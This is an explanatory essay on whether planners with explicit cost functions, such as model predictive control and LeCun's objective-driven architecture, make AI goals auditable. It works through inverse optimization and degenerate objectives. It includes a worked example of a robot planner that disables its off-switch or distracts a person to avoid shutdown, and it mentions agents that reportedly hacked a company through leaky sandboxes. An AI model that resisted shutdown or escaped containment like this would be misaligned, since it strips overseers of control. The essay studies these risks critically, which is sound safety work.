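# Can planning architectures with explicit objectives make an AI system's goals auditable?

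## How a system plans by minimising a stated cost

A planner uses a model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost. Planners run distillation columns in refineries, heat and cool buildings, and guide reusable rockets to their landing pads. Most of them use model predictive control (MPC), a method that engineers in the process industries developed in the 1970s. *Linear quadratic and model predictive control* (Johansson, 2018) traces MPC to a controller that Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker built at Shell Oil in 1973, and counts more than 4,500 documented applications by 1999. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have also fitted AlphaZero, an AI program that plays chess, shogi and Go, into the same framework.

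Each of these systems has a cost function that a person can read. Whether reading it tells an auditor what the system is trying to do depends on how the planner uses the cost to choose actions, and on how well an observer can infer the cost from those actions.

### The planning problem

Engineers describe the situation at any moment by a list of numbers, the state x. For an aircraft the list might hold the altitude, the pitch of the nose and the rate at which the pitch is changing. The action u is whatever the planner can set, such as the angle of the elevators, the movable surfaces that tip the nose up or down. The planner looks N steps ahead, and N is its horizon. It searches for the N actions, beginning with u₀, that solve this problem:

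minimise the sum of ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) over k = 0, …, N − 1, plus m(x_N)

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) and g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 at every step, with x₀ equal to the current state.

The function f is the model, which predicts the next state from the present state and the action. It may consist of equations from physics, or engineers may fit it to data. The stage cost ℓ applies to each predicted step. It often grows with the distance from a target, but in some designs it measures energy, time or money directly. The target may come from outside the formula. In *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), both parts of the cost depend on a task reference, so the same formula can send a machine to different places.

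The constraints g rule out any plan that violates them, however low its cost. In some states no plan satisfies every constraint, which leaves the planner with nothing to carry out. Reiter and colleagues note that engineers therefore often soften a constraint by replacing it with a large penalty in the cost. Since a limit can sit in either place, the term "written objective" covers both the cost and the constraints as they stand in the planner.

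The remaining term, m, is the terminal cost, which the planner adds at the last predicted step to represent everything that happens afterwards. Without it, a planner with a short horizon does not account for costs just beyond its last step. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) states that the more accurately the terminal cost sums up the future, the shorter the horizon can be.

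### One cycle of model predictive control

Johansson gives the example of a Cessna Citation jet flying at 5,000 metres that has to descend by 10 metres. Every quarter of a second, the controller reads the aircraft's current state and solves the planning problem over ten steps, or two and a half seconds of flight, balancing deviations from the target against use of the elevators. The constraints keep the elevators within 15 degrees either way and, for passenger comfort, the pitch within 20 degrees. The solution is a list of ten elevator angles. The controller applies the first and discards the other nine, then starts again a quarter of a second later from the aircraft's actual state.

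The system discards nine tenths of each plan because the later actions rest on predictions that wind and modelling errors will have made inaccurate by the time those actions are due. Planning again from a fresh measurement corrects for this. In *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies*, Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) credit the replanning with some robustness against errors in the model. The procedure is also called receding-horizon control because the end of the plan moves forward with each cycle.

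In Johansson's simulations, the aircraft descended smoothly within its limits under this controller. When he cut the horizon from ten steps to four and kept the same stage cost, the aircraft oscillated without settling, and the planner had no admissible plan for a requested 30-metre change of altitude. The terminal cost was zero, and Johansson remarks that a suitable terminal cost and terminal constraint would fix the problem.

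Three more terms come from the same mathematics. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. MPC's implicit policy is to solve the planning problem from the current state and take the first action. The value function gives the lowest total cost achievable from each state onwards, so it is the ideal terminal cost. Reward is cost with the sign reversed, so maximising reward is equivalent to minimising cost. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system improves its policy by trial and error, usually work with reward, while control engineers work with cost.

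A neural network can also serve as a policy by mapping observations directly to actions. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) uses the term "reactive policies" for such networks. For example, a network might convert camera images into a steering angle through a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. It need not compare alternative plans or contain a cost for comparing them. Its designers used a cost or a reward to train it, but the trained network is a large set of numerical weights. Reiter and colleagues observe that one can interpret the early layers of such a network as estimating a state and the later ones as a policy acting on that state, though nothing in the design enforces this division.

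To lower a vehicle's speed limit in a planner, an engineer edits one number in the constraints and the next plan takes account of it, whereas a reactive network generally needs retraining. However, the planner needs far more computation at every step. The contrast is also less clear when a planner uses a neural network as its model, because the predicted states may then no longer correspond to anything as easy to interpret as a speed or an altitude.

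### A cart on a track

A cart on a straight track makes the arithmetic small enough to do by hand. Its position is x, in metres from a zero mark, and the action u is the distance it moves, so its next position is x + u. The planner looks one step ahead, has no terminal cost, and minimises

q(x + u)² + ru².

The weight q sets the penalty for ending up away from the mark, and r sets the penalty for effort. Planners commonly include a term like ru² to limit effort. MIT's *Underactuated Robotics* explains that for a similar system, with no such penalty and no limit on the input, the best policy would apply infinite force to arrive infinitely fast. Likewise, when r = 0, the cart jumps to the mark in a single move.

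To find the best action, differentiate the cost with respect to u and set the result to zero:

2q(x + u) + 2ru = 0, which gives u = −qx/(q + r).

The cost curves upwards in u as long as q + r is positive, so this point is the minimum. The cart ends the step at x + u = rx/(q + r). With q = r = 1, the action is −x/2 and each move halves the distance to zero, so a cart that starts at 8 metres goes to 4, then 2, then 1.

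Doubling both weights to q = r = 2 makes the action −2x/4, which is still −x/2, so the cart visits exactly the same positions. But the lowest achievable one-step cost, which is the value function of this small problem, is qrx²/(q + r), so the first move from 8 metres costs 32 under the old weights and 64 under the new ones. Someone watching the cart could not tell which weights it was using. Johansson makes the same point when advising students on tuning: "it is the relative weighting between the terms that matters".

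The cart is a very small case of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the planning problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The University of Washington's *LQR* lecture notes describe it as perhaps the simplest decision problem in which states and actions vary continuously. The solution can be written down exactly. The best action is always a fixed multiple of the state, u = −Lx, where the gain L (a single number for the cart, a matrix in general) follows from the model and the weights. For the one-step cart with equal weights, L is 0.5. If the planner looks infinitely far ahead with the same weights, Johansson's formula gives a gain of about 0.618, so the cart covers about 62 per cent of the remaining distance at each move. The gain is higher because the longer horizon includes the cost of any distance still left at later moves.

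### From actions back to costs

Suppose an observer sees the cart go from 8 metres to 4 but has no access to the code. Finding an objective for which an observed decision is optimal is usually called inverse optimization for single decisions, and inverse optimal control or inverse reinforcement learning for sequences of decisions. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) places it in the wider family of inverse problems, in which investigators reason from the effects of a process to its hidden causes. Here the effects are decisions and the process is an optimisation.

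The observer could in principle test a guess at the cost by comparing the observed action with every alternative, but a cart that can move any distance has infinitely many alternatives. Optimality conditions, which are equations that hold at a minimum, make this comparison unnecessary. For the cart, the condition is again that the derivative of the cost is zero. The planner solves this equation for u given q and r, while the observer solves it for the weights given u. Substituting x = 8 and u = −4 gives 8q − 8r = 0, so q = r.

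The observation doesn't show whether the weights are both 1, or 2, or 500. All the objectives that produce the same observed behaviour form an equivalence class, and the observer has found the class but not which member is in the code. Even q = r = 0 is consistent with the observation, although it is a degenerate objective under which every action is equally good. An objective is identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as overall scale. By that standard, the cart's positive weights are identifiable from a single move, because only the ratio r/q matters and the move determines it.

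This success depends on the observer's assumptions of a quadratic cost, the right model and a horizon of one step. An observer who instead believes that the planner looks infinitely far ahead will see the same halving of the distance and infer, correctly given that belief, that r is twice q. Both accounts fit every position the cart will ever visit, so an observer can't determine the ratio from the behaviour without knowing the horizon.

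When actions have limits, the derivative test is replaced by a fuller version, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Each limit gets a multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the limit restricts the action. The multiplier is zero when the action stops short of the limit and can never be negative. The derivative of the cost no longer has to be zero, but the multipliers must balance whatever remains. Suppose the cart can move at most 1 metre per step and, starting at 8 metres, moves the full metre towards zero. The derivative of the cost there is 14q − 2r. The multiplier must equal this amount and cannot be negative, so r is at most 7q. The observer can now infer only a wide range for the ratio of r to q, which the unconstrained cart gave exactly, because the limit determined the move rather than the balance of the weights.

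Watching the cart for longer helps if it reaches a position where its move reveals the ratio of the weights. With equal weights, the cart advances a metre at a time until it is 1 metre from the mark, then moves half a metre, which reveals the ratio exactly. *Positivity certificates in optimal control* (2016) recommends more generally that an observer use more trajectories, because they make the recovered cost more meaningful.

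The same method works for larger problems. In *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023), the unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features, and the KKT conditions relate those weights to a whole demonstrated trajectory, with a multiplier for every limit at every time step. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to observers who see only some components of a decision. Real data also contain noise, so there may be no cost that makes every observed action exactly optimal. Chan and colleagues describe methods that then look for the cost with the smallest misfit. For complicated problems, the KKT conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality. Solvers that follow derivatives generally stop at a local optimum, a plan that no small change improves, and a very different plan may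 have a much lower cost. The cart's cost has only one local minimum, so this problem does not arise there.

Recovering a system's behaviour is a different task from recovering its cost. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026), on models of large populations of interacting decision-makers, separates three tasks: reconstructing the actions along the observed paths, predicting the actions from any other starting point, and finding cost parameters that reproduce what happened. For one version of the LQR, Zhang and Ringh (2023) prove in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* that observed trajectories do not in general determine the cost, but they also construct an estimate whose gain converges to the true gain as data accumulate. That is enough for someone who only wants to forecast the system, but not for an auditor who wants to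 know its goal.

### Three senses of "objective"

The cart's written objective is the formula in the code, with q = r = 1. A revealed objective is one an observer infers from behaviour because the observed actions would optimise it. The intended objective is what the designers wanted the system to achieve, including any performance measure they used to train it. All three can differ, even for a cart on a straight track.

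Suppose the wheels slip, so that the cart covers only 80 per cent of each commanded distance, but the planner's model still predicts x + u. The planner commands a move of half the distance, and the cart covers 40 per cent of it. An observer who sees only the positions and trusts the same faulty model concludes that the weight on effort, r, is 1.5 times the weight on distance, q, although the two are equal in the code. If the designers then let a learning procedure adjust the weights until the slipping cart performed well, the written cost would combine the goal with a correction for the slip.

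The intended objective can differ from both. Perhaps the designers wanted the cart within 10 centimetres of the mark after three moves. If it starts 8 metres away and the weights are equal, it is still 1 metre away after the third move. Lowering r to a quarter of q would meet the target, since the cart would then close four fifths of the remaining gap with each move and finish about 6 centimetres from the mark. The formula q(x + u)² + ru² includes neither the 10-centimetre tolerance nor the three-move limit, so an auditor would have to learn of them from the designers.

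The stage cost has to suit the solver, so designers may replace the quantity they care about with an approximation that is easier to compute with, as Reiter and colleagues note. Johansson warns that not every requirement fits into a quadratic cost. In an example from his notes, a quadrotor drone has a cost on its height error, and the weight on control effort shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the controller brings the height error to zero in a single time step and holds it there at every later step, which is the best possible score. But the drone's vertical velocity keeps alternating between two opposite values, because the cost has no term for velocity.

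## The argument that a written objective makes goals readable

Anyone can find the fault in the quadrotor's cost function by reading it, but nobody can check a reactive network this way. Some researchers hope that AI systems far more capable than today's planners could also pursue goals that people have written down and can inspect. The best-known advocate of such a design is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks.

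### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

*A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) described an agent that acts to optimise an objective, with some parts hardwired and immutable and others trainable. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) developed this into a full architecture, though LeCun presents the document as a position paper rather than a technical one.

The system acts in cycles. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings, and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A trained world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then assigns those states a number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in any action would change the energy. The actor uses this to adjust its sequence in small steps that lower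 the energy. The system then carries out the first action or the first few. In the 2022 paper, LeCun likens this process to model predictive control, and in his 2024 slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, he calls the two identical.

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is fixed rather than trained. It might be low when a legged robot is standing up or has a full battery, and high near extreme heat. The critic is a trained module that predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns from a memory of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them. In planning terms, the intrinsic cost serves as a stage cost and the critic as a terminal cost. A separate module, the configurator, adjusts all the others to suit the task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary by LeCun's employer at the time, listed the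 training of the critic and the construction of the configurator among the details still to be settled.

The 2024 slides divide the objective by purpose instead. A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs, which LeCun describes as immutable terms that ensure safety, apply to every state along the predicted trajectory. Without them, a plan that reached the goal could do damage on the way and still receive the best score.

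The cart example shows that a guardrail can fail if its penalty is too small. Suppose the cart should never stop between the 3-metre and 5-metre marks. Starting from 8 metres with equal weights, it would normally stop at 4 metres, at a cost of 4² + 4² = 32. Stopping at either edge of the forbidden stretch costs 34. A guardrail that adds 1 for stopping inside the stretch raises the cost of the original plan to 33, which is still the lowest, so the cart still stops there. A guardrail that adds 3 raises it to 35, and the cart stops at an edge. A hard constraint would keep the cart from stopping there whatever the other terms were. LeCun wrote of guardrail "costs" in the slides and of guardrail "constraints" in 2026. An auditor would need to know which of these the code contains, and also how finely the planner divides time. If the cart moves from 8 metres to 3 in one step, it crosses the stretch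 without any predicted state falling inside it.

For longer tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of planners, with guardrails at every level. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The upper level minimises the distance to Paris and produces a plan whose first stage is to be at the airport. That predicted state becomes the target for the level below, which minimises the distance to the airport and plans to go down to the street and find a taxi.

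### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

The slides say that such systems would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning, one of the main ways developers shape language models, is further training on examples of the behaviour they want. LeCun repeated the phrase in a February 2025 talk in Paris, which is partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. He reasons that trainers can cover only some of the situations a system will meet. A planner computes its action in each situation from the cost and the guardrails, so these should still govern its behaviour in situations the training examples didn't cover.

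According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for his own company. The company, AMI Labs, lists "controllable and safe" among the four properties of the systems it is building. It says its world models will let these systems plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails", but its statement gives no example of a guardrail. Its intended applications include industrial process control, the field in which MPC began.

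LeCun has kept to this position in 2026. The blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a February post in which he wrote that AI systems should be built so that "they can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying in an April lecture on world models that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

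In October, LeCun discussed incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’, Fortune reports*, quotes him as saying that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay in leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. This is hard to reconcile with his February post, which says that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives. If the agents did as they were asked, the request and the containment left out some limits that mattered, and people can leave the same limits out of a written objective.

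### What an auditor has to assume

LeCun's claim about control is that a system of this kind must pursue the goal that people give it. This leads naturally to a claim about auditing, that if the system can only minimise its cost function, someone who reads that function learns what the system is trying to do. But the step from control to auditing relies on five premises.

1. The objective sits in a known place, where the auditor can read it.
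2. The system's actions really minimise that objective.
3. The terms of the objective refer to things that people understand.
4. No other component carries preferences.
5. The reading predicts what the system will do in new situations.

Johansson's aircraft controller does well on the first four premises. Its cost function and limits are a few lines of mathematics, its states are quantities such as altitude and pitch, its optimisation problem is small enough to solve almost exactly, and it has no trained parts. LeCun's architecture is much more ambitious, so each premise is less likely to hold.

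The intrinsic cost has its own module, which makes the objective much easier to locate than in a reactive network. Yet LeCun writes that the configurator may modulate this module "to drive different behavior at different times". "Immutable" therefore means that training does not alter the intrinsic cost, though its effective form can still change from one task to the next. An auditor would need a record of the configurator's settings as well as the code. The auditor would also need to examine every level of the planning hierarchy. When a person asks to go to Paris, the upper planner produces the targets that the lower planner pursues, so an auditor who looked only at the lower level would find an objective that no person wrote.

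The premise that actions minimise the objective fails when the search is poor. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hoped in the 1950s to solve any problem by search, and had not realised that the search is intractable most of the time. A planner for a complicated world has to settle for a reasonably good plan. If its solver always starts with a route to the left of an obstacle and improves it in small steps, it may never reach a shorter route on the right. An observer could mistake this for a preference for the left, which nothing in the cost would explain. An auditor can check for this problem by running a slower, more thorough solver on the same situations and comparing the costs of the two plans. This test would miss errors in the world model, because both solvers would minimise the cost predicted by the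 same model. The actual result can differ from the prediction, as in the earlier example of the cart with slipping wheels.

Whether people can understand the terms depends on how the system represents states. LeCun tells Manyika that search should take place in an abstract representation that a network has learned. The term labelled "distance to Paris" on a slide would then be, in the code, the distance between two lists of numbers whose individual entries may have no everyday meaning. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which *AMI not AGI?* describes, plans the movements of robot arms towards goals that people supply as images. People can easily understand such an image, but they can't tell from it which features the arm must reproduce. Terms with familiar names can be just as opaque. LeCun suggests an intrinsic cost that falls when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. A detector would have to measure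 that joy, and the planner would minimise a cost based on the detector's output. Someone reading the code could learn from the word "joy" only what the programmer hoped the detector would respond to.

Preferences can enter through the other modules without anyone intending it. The configurator primes perception to extract what is relevant to the task. If this step removes a cyclist from the estimated state, a guardrail about cyclists cannot take effect, and the system will behave as though its cost gave cyclists no weight. A world model that underestimates the danger of fast driving has much the same effect on the chosen plan as a smaller penalty on speed. A trained critic can steer the plan towards states that the fixed part of the cost would not favour. LeCun's slides recommend reinforcement learning for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted,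 so learning continues to change these two modules after the intrinsic cost is fixed.

The last premise concerns what an auditor can do with the objective after reading it, and it can fail even when the other four hold. Anyone can understand a chess program's objective, which is to win. From this, a spectator can predict that a strong program will probably beat a weak one, but not which move it will play next. To predict the move from the objective, the spectator would have to solve the same problem the program solves. The cart's cost function allows exact predictions because the problem takes one line of algebra. An auditor can simulate a large planner in chosen situations, but this covers only the situations somebody thought of. Behavior also depends on settings outside the stage cost, as Johansson showed when he shortened his aircraft's horizon.

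The premise that a written objective lets an auditor predict behavior is also the one the auditor can test most directly. The auditor reads the objective, writes down what it implies the system will do in a new situation, and then checks what the system does. A wrong prediction shows that something in the account is mistaken, but it doesn't by itself show whether the fault lies in the solver, the world model, a hidden preference or the auditor's own reasoning. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because a different objective might have implied the same action.

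### Readable and acceptable are different things

An objective can satisfy all five premises and still be one that no sensible person would want a powerful system to have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the standard example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to stay switched on, and often to acquire resources and influence, because these are useful for many other goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

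Suppose a robot's cost is 1 if the coffee does not arrive and 0 if it does, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected cost is 0.01. Suppose it can instead disable the switch first, which adds 0.001 to the cost for the effort but guarantees that the coffee arrives. This plan has a cost of 0.001, so a planner that considers both will disable the switch. It will do so whenever the cost of the effort is lower than the probability of interruption, even though the cost contains no term for survival or power.

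LeCun replied to this argument in an online discussion preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.

The first reply is right about errands such as deliveries. After the delivery, the cost is 0 whether or not someone switches the robot off, so preventing a shutdown would not lower it. The reply does not apply to the intrinsic cost in LeCun's 2022 paper, which the agent is supposed to keep low "over the long run". If that cost includes a term for low battery charge, the agent has to keep its battery charged for as long as it runs. If people might decide not to recharge the machine, plans that secure its own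 supply of electricity will tend to score better than plans that leave the decision with them. Curiosity, which LeCun also lists as a possible drive, is open-ended too.

Adding a safeguard term, such as a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, would change the calculation above, and the robot would leave the switch alone. It might then lock the door or distract the person who was about to reach for the switch, because the penalty covers neither. Designers would need a term for all interference with human control, including methods they have not imagined, and nobody yet knows how to write one for a system capable of work such as independent scientific research. LeCun's paper suggests social drives, such as a cost that falls when the agent interacts with people or perceives their joy, but it gives no formula for any of them and no argument that they would outweigh the other terms. A planner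 searching for low cost may also find situations in which a detector of human joy gives a high reading even though the people are not doing well. Humans do have drives towards kindness, so some mechanism for them presumably exists, but no one can yet specify it in code.

This is a serious objection to LeCun's claim of safety by design, but a much weaker one to the claim that a written objective can be audited. The calculation about the switch used only the cost, the probability of interruption and a list of available actions, all of which an auditor of a planner might obtain. Someone could therefore have found the problem before the robot ran, and an audit is successful if it shows that a system should not be run. Nobody could do the same calculation for a system whose objective they could not find.

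The objection does show that reading the formula is not enough to audit the robot's goals. Its cost function has terms for coffee and effort, and a reader who checked each term for something harmful would approve it. The danger appears only when the cost function is combined with the model and the planner's available actions, and it grows as the planner becomes able to consider more actions. An auditor who approved the cost function for a robot that could only roll down a corridor would have to repeat the audit if its owners connected it to the internet, even though the cost function had not changed.

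### Whether AI systems should have goals

In his February post, LeCun was replying to Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and later founded the AI safety organisation LawZero. According to LeCun, Bengio had told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, like an idealised human scientist, because goals would give them dangerous drives. LeCun disagreed with "the whole premise". He wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that the right course is to build systems that must pursue the goals people set and respect the guardrails. He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but said this was because they imitate the people who wrote their training text.

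Bengio is concerned about goals that nobody chose. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) presents a research programme for separating goals from understanding of the world. He compares his proposed predictor to the laws of physics, which yield predictions and have no preference about outcomes. In April 2026 he gave a fuller account in an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, and accepted that he could have communicated the idea better. He had focused on predictors that do not act, while companies and their customers want agents that do.

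Bengio's answer is to build the agent out of the predictor. The predictor estimates the probability that a given action will achieve both a goal the user has stated and a safety goal, and the agent chooses actions according to these estimates. Bengio also proposes a more immediate use, in which the predictor estimates the probability that an action by another, untrusted AI system will cause harm, so that a monitor can block the action.

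Bengio's and LeCun's positions are closer than the February exchange suggests. If Bengio's agent picks the action with the highest probability of success, it is a planner whose cost is 1 minus that probability. Like LeCun's architecture, it states its goals explicitly and keeps them separate from the component that makes predictions. Both proposals have people supply the goals and include a separate safety requirement.

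LeCun and Bengio differ over how much can be assumed about the predictor. LeCun treats the world model as a simulator that supplies forecasts to the cost module, and he places the agent's drives in the cost. Bengio wants proof that a trained predictor has no hidden goals, and most of his recent work has gone into finding conditions that would guarantee it. An auditor has reason to side with Bengio, since a world model with preferences could slant its forecasts so that the plan that served those preferences had the lowest predicted cost, without any change to the written objective. When he spoke to Wiblin, Bengio had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that the guarantee would cover harm an AI system does because of implicit or uncontrolled goals, but would not stop people from using the system to do harm.

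The goals in Bengio's design can be ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a distance between learned representations. But a sentence such as "nobody comes to harm" affects actions only through the predictor, whose trained weights determine which events count as harm.

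## Objectives that would explain any behaviour

An auditor can check a planner's written objective by inferring an objective from its actions and comparing the two. A match means little if the inferred objective would fit any behaviour. The cart's zero cost, q = r = 0, is the simplest case, because no observation could be evidence against it.

A planner's model and constraints together determine which behaviours are open to it. With these fixed, an objective is completely degenerate if all of those behaviours are optimal under it, and partly degenerate if a large and varied share of them are. Chan and colleagues use the term "inverse-feasible set" for all the objectives under which an observed decision is exactly optimal. A completely degenerate objective belongs to that set whichever decision is observed.

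### One decision under linear limits

Suppose a planner heats a building that needs at least 10 kilowatts. A boiler can supply up to 12 kilowatts and a heat pump up to 6. The planner minimises c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the kilowatts from the boiler and the pump, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs per kilowatt. An observer who knows the limits but not the costs sees the planner choose 4 kilowatts from the boiler and 6 from the pump.

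This choice lies at a corner, where the demand for heat and the pump's maximum both bind. The planner could leave the corner by replacing a kilowatt from the pump with one from the boiler, which adds c₁ − c₂ to the cost, or by running the boiler harder than necessary, which adds c₁. Every other permitted plan combines these two changes. The choice is therefore optimal exactly when c₁ is at least c₂ and c₁ is not negative. With linear costs, some corner always achieves the minimum, so comparing the four corners is enough to check any pair of costs:

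| c₁ | c₂ | Cost of (4, 6) | Cost of (10, 0) | Cost of (12, 0) | Cost of (12, 6) | Is (4, 6) optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 42 | yes |
| 10 | 9 | 94 | 100 | 120 | 174 | yes |
| 1 | −5 | −26 | 10 | 12 | −18 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | yes, tied |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, tied |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 24 | no |

On a graph with c₁ across and c₂ up, the compatible costs fill a wedge with its tip at the origin. One edge runs through (1, 1) and the other through (0, −1). The wedge is a cone, meaning that multiplying a compatible cost by a positive number gives another compatible cost. It covers 135 of the 360 degrees, so the observation rules out five eighths of the possible directions.

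Normalisation, which means fixing the overall scale, rules out the solution in which every cost is zero. If the costs must be non-negative and add up to 1, c₁ can still be anything from 0.5 to 1, so the pump might cost nothing or as much as the boiler. Occasionally a normalisation does leave a single answer. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) gives an example in which the cone runs from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and a ban on negative costs leaves only (1, 0). That result depends mostly on the ban, which an observer would need some independent reason to believe.

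Watching the planner repeat the same choice does not shrink the cone either. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the cone at a corner depends only on the corner. They also show that corners are the normal case. If the limits are bounded and the costs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best decision is a single corner with probability one.

Their method pools many noisy observations of one decision, and reports both the decision and the costs compatible with it. In tests with ten variables, the median error in the estimated decision fell from 1.5 to 0.06 as the number of observations rose from 10 to 10,000. The estimated cost did not improve. They measured the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true costs, which is 1 when the two have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The median cosine stayed between 0.07 and 0.23 across problems of 10 to 50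 variables. One rival method reached between 0.28 and 0.74, but none of the methods identified the true cost.

An analyst who wants a single answer needs a rule for picking one cost from the cone. According to Chan and colleagues, the most common rule in the literature is to take the compatible cost closest to a prior guess. This is awkward for an audit because the rule returns any guess that is already in the cone unchanged. If the guess is the designers' own claim that the costs are 10 and 9, the rule returns 10 and 9, but it would also have returned a claim of 3 and 1. A guess of 2 and 3 is outside the cone, and the closest compatible cost by straight-line distance is 2.5 and 2.5, which makes every split of the 10 kilowatts equally good.

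Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) measures whether an old decision is still good in new conditions by the gap between its cost and the lowest achievable cost. The ambiguity does not matter if all the compatible costs give nearly the same gap. Suppose the owners install a larger boiler. Every cost in the cone still makes 4 and 6 optimal, so the gap is always zero, and the auditor can tell that the old plan is still good without knowing the true costs. But suppose cold weather makes the pump's heat 50% more expensive. The old plan remains optimal if the original costs were 3 and 1, but if they were 10 and 9, it costs 121 and the best plan costs 100. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the old plan is still good without knowing more about the costs.

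### When the limits are also unknown

Now suppose the observer sees 6 kilowatts from the boiler and 5 from the pump. Neither machine is at a limit and the building receives more heat than it needs, so the planner could have slightly raised or lowered either machine's output. Unless both costs are zero, one of those changes would have lowered the total cost. In a separate paper on goodness of fit, Chan and colleagues exclude zero costs by making the absolute values of the costs add up to 1. They then look for the costs under which the smallest change to the decision would make it optimal. They prove that it is enough to find the nearest limit and take the cost vector perpendicular to it. Here the nearest limit is the demand for 10 kilowatts, about 0.71 away, so the method returns a cost of 0.5 for each machine. Those numbers come from the shape of the demand constraint, and the planner's real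 costs may be quite different.

The extra kilowatt might be waste or a safety margin. Radiotherapy planners, for example, allow for the patient's breathing and for misalignment with the machine, so a plan that looks wasteful may be optimal under stricter limits that the observer doesn't know about. Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, therefore estimate the coefficients of the constraints as well as the objective.

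Chan and Kaw point out that if nothing restricts the coefficients, the analyst can always make the observed decision exactly optimal. In the heating example, the analyst need only suppose that the boiler delivers five sixths of its rated heat. The building then receives 5 + 5 = 10 kilowatts, the plan lies exactly on the demand limit, and costs in the ratio 5 to 6 make it optimal. A similar assumption would make any other plan optimal. To prevent this, Chan and Kaw rely on outside knowledge, either as restrictions on the coefficients or as prior estimates that the answer should stay close to. They also need an assumption to stop the method from setting all of a constraint's coefficients to zero, which could make the constraint disappear.

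An auditor with access to a planner's code has an advantage, because they can read the limits on its actions. But strict limits also make the planner's objective harder to infer from its behaviour. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014), which deals with sequences of actions, shows that removing alternatives from a system can only enlarge the set of objectives that fit its behaviour. In the extreme case, where actions have no effect, every objective fits. A planner whose limits determine nearly every action may behave very well in testing and reveal almost nothing about its objective, which would start to matter only when somebody relaxed the limits.

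### Journeys that all cost the same

Sequences of actions allow degenerate objectives that are harder to recognise than an objective that is always zero. *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014), contains the best examples. In one, a system's position x lies between −1 and 1 and changes at rate u (x′ = u), with a speed of at most 1 in either direction. The system must end at the origin, with no time limit, and its stage cost is −2xu per unit of time.

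Under this cost, every route to the origin is optimal. As the system moves, x² changes at the rate 2xu, so the accumulated cost equals the amount by which x² has fallen. Since x² is zero at the origin, the total cost is the starting value of x². From 0.8 the total is 0.64, whether the system goes directly to the origin, moves out to 1 first, or stands still for an hour before moving.

The cart has an equivalent, the stage cost x² − (x + u)². If the cart goes from 8 metres to 4 and then to 0, the stage costs are 48 and 16, which total 64. If it first goes the wrong way, to 12, and then to 0, they are −80 and 144, which also total 64.

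Anyone reading −2xu would probably misread it as a reward for leaving the origin, because this cost is negative when the system moves away and positive when it approaches. The system does receive a reward at each moment it moves away, but an equal penalty cancels it on the way back. More generally, if a cost is the rate of change of any smooth function of the state that is zero at the destination, the total depends only on the starting point. Adding such a term to an ordinary cost leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, a fact that reinforcement learning researchers use in reward shaping.

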